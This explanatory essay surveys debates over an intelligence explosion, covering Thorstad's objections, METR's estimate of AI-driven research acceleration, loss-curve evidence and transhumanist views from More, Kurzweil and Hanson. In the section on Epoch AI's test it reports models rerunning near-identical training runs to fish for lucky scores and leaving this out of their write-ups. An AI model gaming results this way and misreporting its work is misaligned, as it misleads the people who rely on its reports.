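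### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the growth that would have to follow, so his objections mainly concern the amplification premise.

Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis needs. Its advocates usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Most models therefore use hyperbolic growth. In one that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing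 it is possible is not enough.

He then argues that good ideas get harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In his view machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a slight decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

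Thorstad is right that the difficulty compounds, but the number of researchers compounds too, so doublings could speed up or slow down even as research productivity falls. Suppose each doubling makes the next one 1.5 times as hard. After ten doublings the work is 58 times as hard, but there are 1,024 times as many machine researchers to do it, so the eleventh doubling takes about an eighteenth as long as the first. If each doubling instead makes the next one 2.5 times as hard, the eleventh takes more than nine times as long as the first.

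His main example of falling research productivity, computer chips, counts against him. The β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips puts returns at about 5, far above the dividing line. Chip research was done by people, whose numbers grew much more slowly than chip performance, so it did not run away. For the whole American economy, returns are only about 0.3, which would rule out a runaway by this route. The dispute is therefore about whether AI research resembles chip design or the economy in general.

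Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Algorithms have the same weakness as the firm with its safety inspection. If programmers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, it can never become more than ten times faster. Some components, such as search methods, may already be close to the best possible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these programs use 50% of a chip's capacity, engineers can double that only once. AI could therefore bring a "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining bottleneck prevents further large gains.

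Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not stop research that takes us a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The extension premise could therefore be true, and machines could be well above human level without being a thousand times more intelligent. Such machines might still cause a break in history, depending on what they can do.

### Would anyone notice?

Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, asks what an intelligence explosion would look like to those who live through it. He imagines a society of software minds inside a computer. If engineers speed up the whole simulated world, including its inhabitants, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the simulated world speed up. They may record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but eventually they fall too far behind.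 The society might also look like noise to them, because efficiently compressed information looks random.

His point is that speed and intelligence are different things. Vinge had made the same point when he doubted that a thousand years of accelerated dog life would add up to any human insight. Yudkowsky's halving example describes a speed explosion. Machines would get through more work, but they might never have thoughts that a slower mind could not.

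Intelligence may also have a maximum. Thinking faster can't improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy exists for chess too, although no real computer could work it out. Hutter helped develop a measure that scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, and this measure has a maximum score. He doubts that people are already near it but says he can't rule it out.

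The choice of scale can even create or remove a singularity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill I rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. If we measure skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's skill becomes infinite when I reaches 1. This is a serious problem for claims that machines will be "a thousand times more intelligent". It affects the growth rule above much less, because A measures computing power, not intelligence.

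Hutter's doubts weaken the claim that intelligence would become infinite, but they give little reason to think that history would carry on as usual. In his own scenario, people outside may have to compete for resources with machines that are converting matter into computers on a massive scale, and they could see this happening without understanding the machines' thoughts.

### An explosion in software alone

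New chips take years to design and factories take years to build, which seems to rule out a very fast explosion. Hutter thought an explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. But in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software could produce better researchers quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns, without additional chips.

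Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates imply that software progress does not sustain an acceleration if the research workforce stays the same size. Eth and Davidson base their case on the extra feedback loop that appears when software does the research, and on evidence that returns in this field may be above 1. They answer the fishing argument by comparing how fast ideas get harder to find with how fast the research workforce grows.

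Eth and Davidson also consider two bottlenecks. Training a new model from scratch takes months, but developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the training, or improve existing models instead. Experiments need a lot of computing power, but researchers might learn more from smaller ones. Nobody has shown that these workarounds would work for long.

Software has had plenty of room to improve so far. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But companies made these improvements while their computing power for experiments was growing rapidly, so we can't infer from this how fast software would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

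Runaway improvement in software might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. Machines might become superhuman at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as optimizing code, but improve much more slowly at other tasks. Algorithms could then improve at an accelerating rate without a comparable change in the rest of the economy.

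### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed investigation of this loop in November 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

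The scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so real-world abilities may not have improved as much.

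According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The investigators saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

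Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two inputs equal weight, improving methods three times as fast requires a ninefold speed-up in labour.

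Cotra puts the figure at four to nine at this stage. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, the estimate depends heavily on the model. If labour counted for two-thirds of the input to discoveries instead of half, a threefold speed-up would need only about five times as much labour. Code output is also an unreliable guide. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a post listed among the organisation's *Notes* that eight times as much code per person plausibly means a speed-up of more than two but far less than eight.

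A rival explanation involves no feedback from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show one similar jump about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

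When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which weakens its headline figure. The drop fits this explanation, since you would expect it if other companies had already had their jump. METR suggests two other reasons: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. The public figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, though the redacted evidence might be.

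METR's assessment bears on the amplification premise, although it concerns an earlier stage than the premise, which is about machines that already surpass people. The assessment makes it likely that AI now helps substantially to produce better AI, but it does not show that each gain leads to a larger one. That would require scores to keep rising faster and faster, and one change of slope is equally compatible with a single jump in pace. Cotra replies that even a steady doubled pace requires ever more help from AI, because the problems are getting harder. This is a good point if AI caused the jump, but it does not rule out the rival explanation.

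### OpenAI's loss curve

A second set of figures avoids the problem of reasoning training because it comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in November and proposed it as a shared measure of progress.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the results of OpenAI's tests of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the results, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would take more than four years at the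 old rate.

Late reasoning training can't explain this bend, but a recovery from failed pretraining might. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The company could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, the slow period before 2026 was the exception, and the steep line that follows will flatten once OpenAI has caught up. The steep line covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a recovery from the start of a runaway.

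Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and noted that loss leaves out everything models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss data are therefore only indirect evidence about the amplification premise. They show that one part of AI development got much faster, but not how much of the work AI did.

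### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could carry out the whole process of discovery alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The technique was new to both models, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Each had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method, and the researchers compared the gains with those of the human invention.

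Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, or 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear, so people had to check all the results.

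Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This is evidence that AI still needed human researchers. It bears most directly on the extension premise and on any explosion that requires full automation. But it comes from a single, demanding task. Owen and Bye compared the models with a human method that had worked well enough to be published, and most human attempts at a new method probably fail too. They also report that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

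A company can speed up its research greatly while people still do an essential part of it, so the result need not contradict METR's. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if people must do a tenth of the work at their old pace, AI can speed up the research at most tenfold, which is about Cotra's estimate. To go much further, AI would have to take over the work people still do, which probably includes choosing promising ideas and noticing when a result is only noise.

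### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures in September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared. They assume that the efficiency of AI methods and total research effort both triple every year, which puts returns to research effort at 1. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on a common index of AI ability. If every point made research 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would roughly double research productivity. That would double efficiency again, and the process would sustain itself.

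They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research productivity by only about 1.5, so each improvement is smaller than the one that led to it. They conclude that AI progress was not yet driving its own acceleration, though the feedback was getting stronger.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also compares such feedback with a threshold, using a "recursive reproduction number". Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, like infections in an epidemic that is dying out. On the figures of Cunningham and colleagues, the number is about 0.6. An improvement would then lead to further gains of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 times its original size, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. Feedback below the threshold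 could therefore still more than double the pace of progress over time. A doubling like the one METR measured at Anthropic could occur on either side of the threshold.

The estimate of 0.6 is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure of tenfold annual growth in the efficiency of AI methods, instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, returns rise to 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort grows ninefold a year, returns fall to 0.5 and the required gain rises to about 31%. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how fast their methods improve and how they divide research spending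 between people, experiments and AI agents.

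## Why do some transhumanists reject the singularity?

Several of the best-known transhumanists doubt that a machine will suddenly determine what people become. Transhumanism began as a philosophy about what people should choose to become, and an intelligence explosion that ran on its own would leave them little to decide. Max More has argued since 1998 that the change will be a surge, fast by historical standards but continuous.

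### Principles for steering

Max More set out transhumanism in a 1990 essay, "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". He defined it as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition", so it concerned the direction of change as well as its speed. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as writing that science, technology and reason "must be harnessed to our extropic values".

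"Extropic" comes from "extropy", which More's circle used as an opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) defines extropy as the extent of a living or organisational system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. He says it is only a metaphor for what helps people flourish and is "not meant as a real entity or force". Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about a process that speeds itself up, whereas extropy is a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement.

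More revised his Extropian principles several times. An early version had five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Their initials spell "Best do it so", a slogan explained in Hibbert, Eder and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. By 2003 there were seven:

- Perpetual progress: keep seeking more intelligence, longer life and fewer limits
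- Self-transformation: improve yourself through effort, reason and technology
- Practical optimism: expect good results, but work for them
- Intelligent technology: treat technology as a means to a better life
- Open society: protect free speech and avoid concentrated power
- Self-direction: take responsibility for your own life and respect other people's freedom
- Rational thinking: question your beliefs, including these principles

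Practical optimism and self-direction fit badly with the idea that the future will arrive whatever anyone does.

About twenty people, including More, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, wrote the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998 for the newly founded World Transhumanist Association. Neither the original nor its 2009 revision mentions a singularity. The original opens with the prediction that "Humanity will be radically changed by technology in the future." Most of the remaining points set out what should be done. The signatories wanted research into the consequences of this change and a moral right for people to extend their abilities. They feared both needless bans and the extinction of intelligent life through war or accident. The 2009 revision opens more cautiously, with "Humanity stands to be profoundly affected by science and technology in the future."

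Bostrom's philosophical reason for enhancement is that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are presumably a tiny part of what is possible, and we can't judge the rest until we can explore it. He thinks this exploration requires global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. His 2005 history of transhumanism goes back to the search for immortality in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and presents the singularity as one idea among many, and one that transhumanists disagree about.

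More added a rule for public decisions in 2004, the proactionary principle, which he presents on his website, *Strategic Philosopher*, as one of his main contributions. He wrote it in response to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form blocks a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Under More's rule, anyone who proposes a restriction has to justify it with scientific evidence instead of popular fears, and count the benefits that the restriction would prevent. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and kill 50 people. A five-year delay would then mean a net loss of 4,750 lives, which regulators may overlook because nobody can name the people who would have lived.

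The principle works best when people can correct their mistakes. Regulators can withdraw a drug after the first deaths, but they may have no second chance with a machine that becomes uncontrollable within days. So the principle suits a surge much better than a sudden break, and someone who expects a break has good reason to make an exception for AI.

Other transhumanists want governments to have more control over how technology develops. In a 2007 talk published by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the speaker hoped that "technoprogressive" transhumanists, who are mostly on the left, could "come in from the cold" and influence public policy.

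### Many technologies at different speeds

The transhumanist programme relies on many separate technologies. A treatment for ageing, a drug that improves memory and a device that connects the brain to a computer each need their own research and trials, and a person can accept one and refuse the others. Max More thinks people will probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence arrives.

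Suppose three such technologies go on sale in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Another 2% of adults adopt each one every year until half of adults have it, and people decide about each one independently.

| Year | Longer life (from 2030) | Better memory (from 2040) | Brain interface (from 2050) | Adults with all three | Adults with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 2055 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% | 31.5% |
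| 2065 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 2075 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Each product has a launch date, but there is no date on which the population becomes posthuman.

If the same people instead buy all three enhancements, half of all adults would have all of them by 2075 and the other half would have none. Sandberg worried about this in 1998, because people who benefit from one technology can often afford the next one sooner. He thought the outcome depended on whether inventions spread faster than new ones appear. His hopeful example was the mobile phone, which Swedes nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when only the rich had one. By 1998 a large share of Swedes owned one, and it no longer signalled status.

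Individual choice also gives people less control than it seems. If most students take a memory drug, examiners may set harder exams, which would put students who refuse the drug at a disadvantage. Nobody chose this result, even though each student chose freely whether to take the drug. This is a serious problem for the claim that people's values decide the direction of technology, and it is one reason some transhumanists turned to public policy.

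Gradual enhancement doesn't rule out a singularity either, since enhanced researchers could develop stronger enhancements. But drug trials take years, so this loop would run much more slowly than one in software.

### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited scientists, novelists and transhumanists to criticise Vinge's concept of the singularity, and the debate continued that September on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson thought Vinge had confused a jump in output with faster growth. If minds become quicker or cleverer, some kinds of work become cheaper. An economy growing by 3% a year might become 20% larger, but afterwards it would still grow by 3% a year. To raise the growth rate permanently, the improvements have to keep coming, and Hanson pointed out that the easy ones run out, an effect Bloom and colleagues measured many years later.

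Hanson also criticised Yudkowsky's argument that computer speeds would double in ever shorter times, which Hutter later found compelling. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without making hardware improve three times as fast. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sequence of doublings to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible forecast.

Hanson accepted that growth could become explosive. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes two modes of growth. In the slow mode, people invest only while the return makes it worth waiting for their money. If technology raises returns, they invest more until returns fall again. In the fast mode, returns stay so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Hanson expected the switch to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half, based on historical trends.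 A new technology could bring it forward, but only by raising returns enormously.

The other main dispute was about prediction. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, a more capable mind could explain a great deal to them. He expected prediction to get gradually harder the further ahead we look, as it does now, instead of becoming impossible past a certain point.

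Bostrom raised an objection that is central to transhumanism. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well, because nobody can foresee how actions now would affect it. He thought some knowledge was possible. The builders of a superintelligence might be able to give it certain values, from which we could predict roughly what it would do with its power. This assumes that the builders succeed, and Bostrom accepted that they might make a serious mistake.

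In reply, Vinge reduced his case to two modest claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows will be harder to understand than past advances. He still thought a very fast takeoff was most likely, but he allowed that it might be slow, or that there might be no singularity at all if people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate, complaining that "singularity" had come to seem to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. More's surge would count as a singularity under that definition.

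### More's two objections

Max More accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI. But in 1998 he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically, or that the world would change within days or weeks once it existed.

He disputed the first assumption, arguing that a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower minds. Human researchers already had human-level intelligence but had not built anything smarter. He expected a few fast machines to change little. Millions working together would make impressive progress, but further large gains in intelligence might still take years, decades or even centuries.

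This is now the weaker of his two objections. Researchers have since built machines that solve mathematical problems the researchers could not solve themselves. Software is also easy to copy, so a company with enough chips could run very many copies of the first human-level machine. More's point about experiments is stronger, because the need for them may also limit an explosion in software today.

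More disputed the second assumption by arguing that a superintelligence would need money, materials and cooperation to change anything outside a computer, so it would have to work largely at the pace of existing organisations. Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he argued, its effects would be continuous. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), because a superintelligence could then make physical changes without much human help.

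The two objections are independent. Even if the objection about intelligence fails, someone can still expect a surge because factories and laws change slowly. More is wrong about the world as a whole only if machines quickly become superhuman and also find a way around those slower processes.

### Three kinds of singularity

When More and Kurzweil debated the singularity in 2002, More distinguished three meanings of the term. The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future. Some people put it at a fixed date, such as 2035, while others think it moves forward as we do. The second is runaway machine intelligence, which he associates with Moravec. The third is the surge, in which people become posthuman in stages.

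More's use of the word "singularity" shifted over time. In 1998 he offered the surge as an alternative to the singularity, but in 2002 he described it as a kind of singularity. By 2012 he was again reserving the word for curves that look exponential "until they become vertical", as 33rd Square reports. Part of the dispute is therefore about words. More also said in 2002 that the surge would be "an unprecedented break from the past", even though it would not be discontinuous. A thirty-year transition is gradual to someone living through it but looks very abrupt on a chart of human history.

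More called this future highly likely but not inevitable. A terrorist attack with biological weapons might destroy humanity, or a culture might turn against change. He thought such a revolt was unlikely to stop progress everywhere, but very likely to stop it somewhere. A woman who dies in childbirth because her culture denies her medical care gains nothing from a rising world average. He was also wary of calling progress inevitable because Enlightenment thinkers had done the same, and he feared that the belief would make people passive. He put the posthuman singularity between 2020 and 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

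### Kurzweil's stones in a stream

Kurzweil replied that two world wars, the Cold War and many economic and social upheavals had not affected the main trends even slightly. He said the Great Depression was only a small deviation, after which the economy returned to where it would have been anyway. He compared religious and cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

The dent looks smaller or larger depending on the scale of the chart. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and did not return to its earlier trend until the early 1940s, a delay of about ten years. Kurzweil put the gap between More's best guess and his own date of 2045 at about five years, so a delay as long as the Depression's would be about twice as long as that gap.

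Kurzweil's comparison of technological progress to a stream flowing around obstacles fits some cases. In 2002, when opponents of research on human embryos were trying to restrict work with stem cells, he predicted that scientists would learn to turn one type of cell directly into another. In 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. But technology doesn't always get around an obstacle. Concorde made its last flight in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

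More's deeper objection was that technologies advance at different rates and the slower ones hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil agreed that the rates differ but not that the slower technologies hold back the faster ones, since farmers who still plough with oxen have not slowed down the chip maker Intel. His example involves two technologies that don't depend on each other, but a treatment for ageing can't be sold without clinical trials, so slow trials would delay it.

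Kurzweil's own figures support More's argument. He estimated that software developers double their productivity every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubles every year. At those rates, over 24 years developers would become 16 times as productive, and the same money would buy nearly 17 million times as much computing power. In a project that needs both, most of the time will soon go to developing the software. Kurzweil's answer was to copy the working principles of the brain, but that also required slow research by neuroscientists.

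### What the brakes are

More returned to the subject in two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. The table lists the brakes he has described since 1998.

| Brake | How it slows change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Firms have invested in older equipment and built their business around it | Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity |
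| Organisational | Firms must redesign jobs and incentives before a new tool pays off | A shared customer database fails if salespeople keep their best leads to themselves |
| Regulatory | Countries make different rules, so a technology spreads unevenly | A company may have to adapt the same AI product for each market |
| Psychological and cultural | People distrust new technology or prefer what they know | Staff keep to old routines after their employer buys new software |
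| Intellectual | Faster thinking does not supply better ideas about intelligence | A researcher who thinks quickly still has to wait for an experiment |

There is good evidence for the economic and organisational brakes. American factories, for example, took forty years to benefit from electricity. Kurzweil replied that organisations that can't change will not thrive. New firms can design their work around a technology from the start, but they need time to grow and take customers from old ones, so competition shortens the delay without removing it.

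The first four brakes slow the use of technology much more than they slow research inside an AI company, which can use its own models without persuading a hospital or a foreign regulator. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy barely changed. Only the intellectual brake would directly slow the explosion, and its strength depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which is unsettled.

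More also wrote in 2002 that psychological resistance will no longer hold back progress much once people understand thought and emotion well enough to adjust them. He concluded that Kurzweil's curves might overstate progress early on and understate it at the end, which would make the last stage more abrupt than the curves show. For example, suppose inventions normally take 20 years to reach most people, and this delay shrinks to nothing over a decade. Thirty years' worth of inventions then reach people in those ten years, so change feels three times as fast even if inventors work at the same pace.

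More was unsure how long the brakes would delay the transition, and guessed in 2002 that it might be two years or twenty. He seems to have become more cautious since. Giulio Prisco, a friend from the Extropian days, reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. More recommends preserving people at very low temperatures after death, because medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. Prisco used to find the movement's timelines too optimistic, but recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful.

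### Transhumanists who put the singularity first

Other transhumanists consider the singularity central. The Extropians' FAQ included "When will the Singularity occur?", which takes for granted that it will. In 1998 Yudkowsky took one of the most extreme positions, writing that every intelligent species reaches a singularity unless it destroys itself first, and that his loyalty was to the singularity before humanity. He now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so these statements show how widely opinion ranged at the time rather than what he believes today.

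His later view is closer to More's in that he also thinks values matter. He argues that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth. People would then have only one chance to steer, before the machine starts, whereas in More's surge they could keep correcting their course for decades. The disagreement about speed is therefore also about when the important decisions have to be made.

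Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. He told More that he preferred "post biological" to "post human" as a name for the period after the singularity, because the minds of that period would come from human designs and have the better human values.

Vinge raised a problem for anyone who expects to pass smoothly through the change. An embryo develops into a child by continuous steps, but their lives are so different that calling the child an enhanced embryo misses almost everything important. If posthumans differ from us as much, a surge might keep history continuous without preserving much of the people who began it. Max More can reply that he does not want to preserve human nature as it is, since he likes Nietzsche's image of man as a bridge and not a goal.

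### Could anyone tell a surge from a singularity?

More's surge and Kurzweil's singularity are hard to tell apart by observation. Kurzweil said in 2002 that his laws implied "at least a 'surge' form of Singularity", and the two men predicted nearly the same dates. More also expected events to converge on Kurzweil's models as the singularity approached. They disagree mainly about what happens before then and whether anything could stop it. We can't tell whether it was inevitable by observing only one course of history.

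The surge does differ clearly from a takeoff in hours or weeks:

| What to observe | Surge | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time from human-level AI to far superhuman AI | Years, decades or longer | Hours to about a year |
| Who changes first | Some people, in stages | Machines, while people stay much as they are |
| Order of achievements | Probably much longer lives before superintelligence | Superintelligence first, and perhaps longer lives as a result |
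| Inventions waiting for wide use | Many, until late in the transition | Few, because machines put them into practice themselves |

Economic growth offers a more exact test. *Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list post, interprets Vinge's idea as very high growth driven by the rising productivity of computer labour. If world growth rose smoothly from 3% to 30% a year over fifty years, it would stay between 5% and 15% for about 24 years. If the same rise took five years, growth would be in that range for less than two and a half years. A long period of growth at 5% to 15% would therefore be strong evidence for a surge.

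"Rejecting the singularity" can mean different things. Hanson criticized Vinge's argument in 1998, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he expects a greater discontinuity than the agricultural or industrial revolution, probably because of human-level machines. He rejects the idea of a wall beyond which we can't predict the future, and the idea of a sudden takeoff by a lone machine, but he accepts a break in economic growth. Max More rejects the break in growth as well.

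Current productivity figures do not favour either side. A reader of More's August 2025 essay pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. The long-run slowdown is real, but the reader overstated it by claiming that growth was faster in the earlier of any two equal, consecutive periods since 1950. Growth during the internet surge of 1996–2004 was faster than in the eight years before it. Someone replying on More's site, apparently More himself, agreed that there was no sign yet of faster growth, but added that many believers in the singularity expect a sudden change of phase, which would not show up in the trend beforehand.

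That defence reconciles today's figures with a sudden takeoff, but not with Kurzweil's forecast. He expects a smooth trend and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, regards growth in labour productivity as the main source of rising incomes, so a long productivity slowdown is evidence against his forecast. More's brakes also explain slow growth, but because he never said how strong they are, they could explain almost any delay before 2100.

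Kurzweil told More that new technologies were already spreading faster, judging by how long each took to reach a quarter of Americans. Those figures mostly cover things people can simply buy and use, like televisions and mobile phones. More's argument is about hospitals, factories and offices, which have to reorganise their work. A fairer test would track how long these organisations take to get measurable gains from a new tool. If that delay falls from decades to a year or two while people still run them, More will have lost his main reason for expecting a surge rather than a singularity.

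## Are these religious or utopian stories in technical language?

Max More distrusted the idea of a sudden break partly because it could turn into a religion. In More and Kurzweil, the record of their 2002 exchange, he warned about "Passive Singularitarians", who expect the singularity to save them and so feel no responsibility for the future. He thought the danger was greatest if people expected the singularity at a particular moment, as the inevitable result of other people's work. He already knew of life-extension supporters who apparently neglected exercise and diet because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought Vinge's remark that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye" came close to promising a "Future Rapture", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will suddenly carry the saved up to heaven.

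Outside critics go further. Some argue that these ideas grew out of Christianity, some that people believe them without evidence, and others that their supporters promise a perfect society without asking who will hold power in it. A claim with religious origins can still have good evidence, so we have to test each criticism separately.

### From monks to mind uploading

The historian David Noble made the broadest historical case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). According to Noble, early Christian thought held that crafts such as weaving and metalwork belonged to fallen human life and could not help save anyone. In the ninth century, the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena treated them as part of the knowledge humans had in Eden, so people could recover their lost likeness to God by practising them. Noble traced this hope from medieval monasteries through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons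 to space flight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, describes a long tradition of technological millennialism, the belief that science will soon bring a transformed age. An early example is Bacon's 1626 novel *New Atlantis*, whose scientists try to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. In the 1790s the French mathematician Condorcet hoped that people would one day die only from accidents or very slow decline. Max More is so attached to this tradition that he has proposed replacing the Christian calendar with one that starts in 1620, when Bacon published *Novum Organum*, as Thomas (2024) reports in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. A critic could read this proposal as a rejection of Christianity or as an imitation of it, so it is weak evidence for either.

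Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, came closer to today's ideas. He taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring every dead ancestor back to life, and to settle other planets to make room for them. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to bring back the dead, as very exact computer simulations. But Fedorov thought the living owed this to the dead and would have to work for it together. In that respect he is more like a transhumanist with a programme than a forecaster of the singularity.

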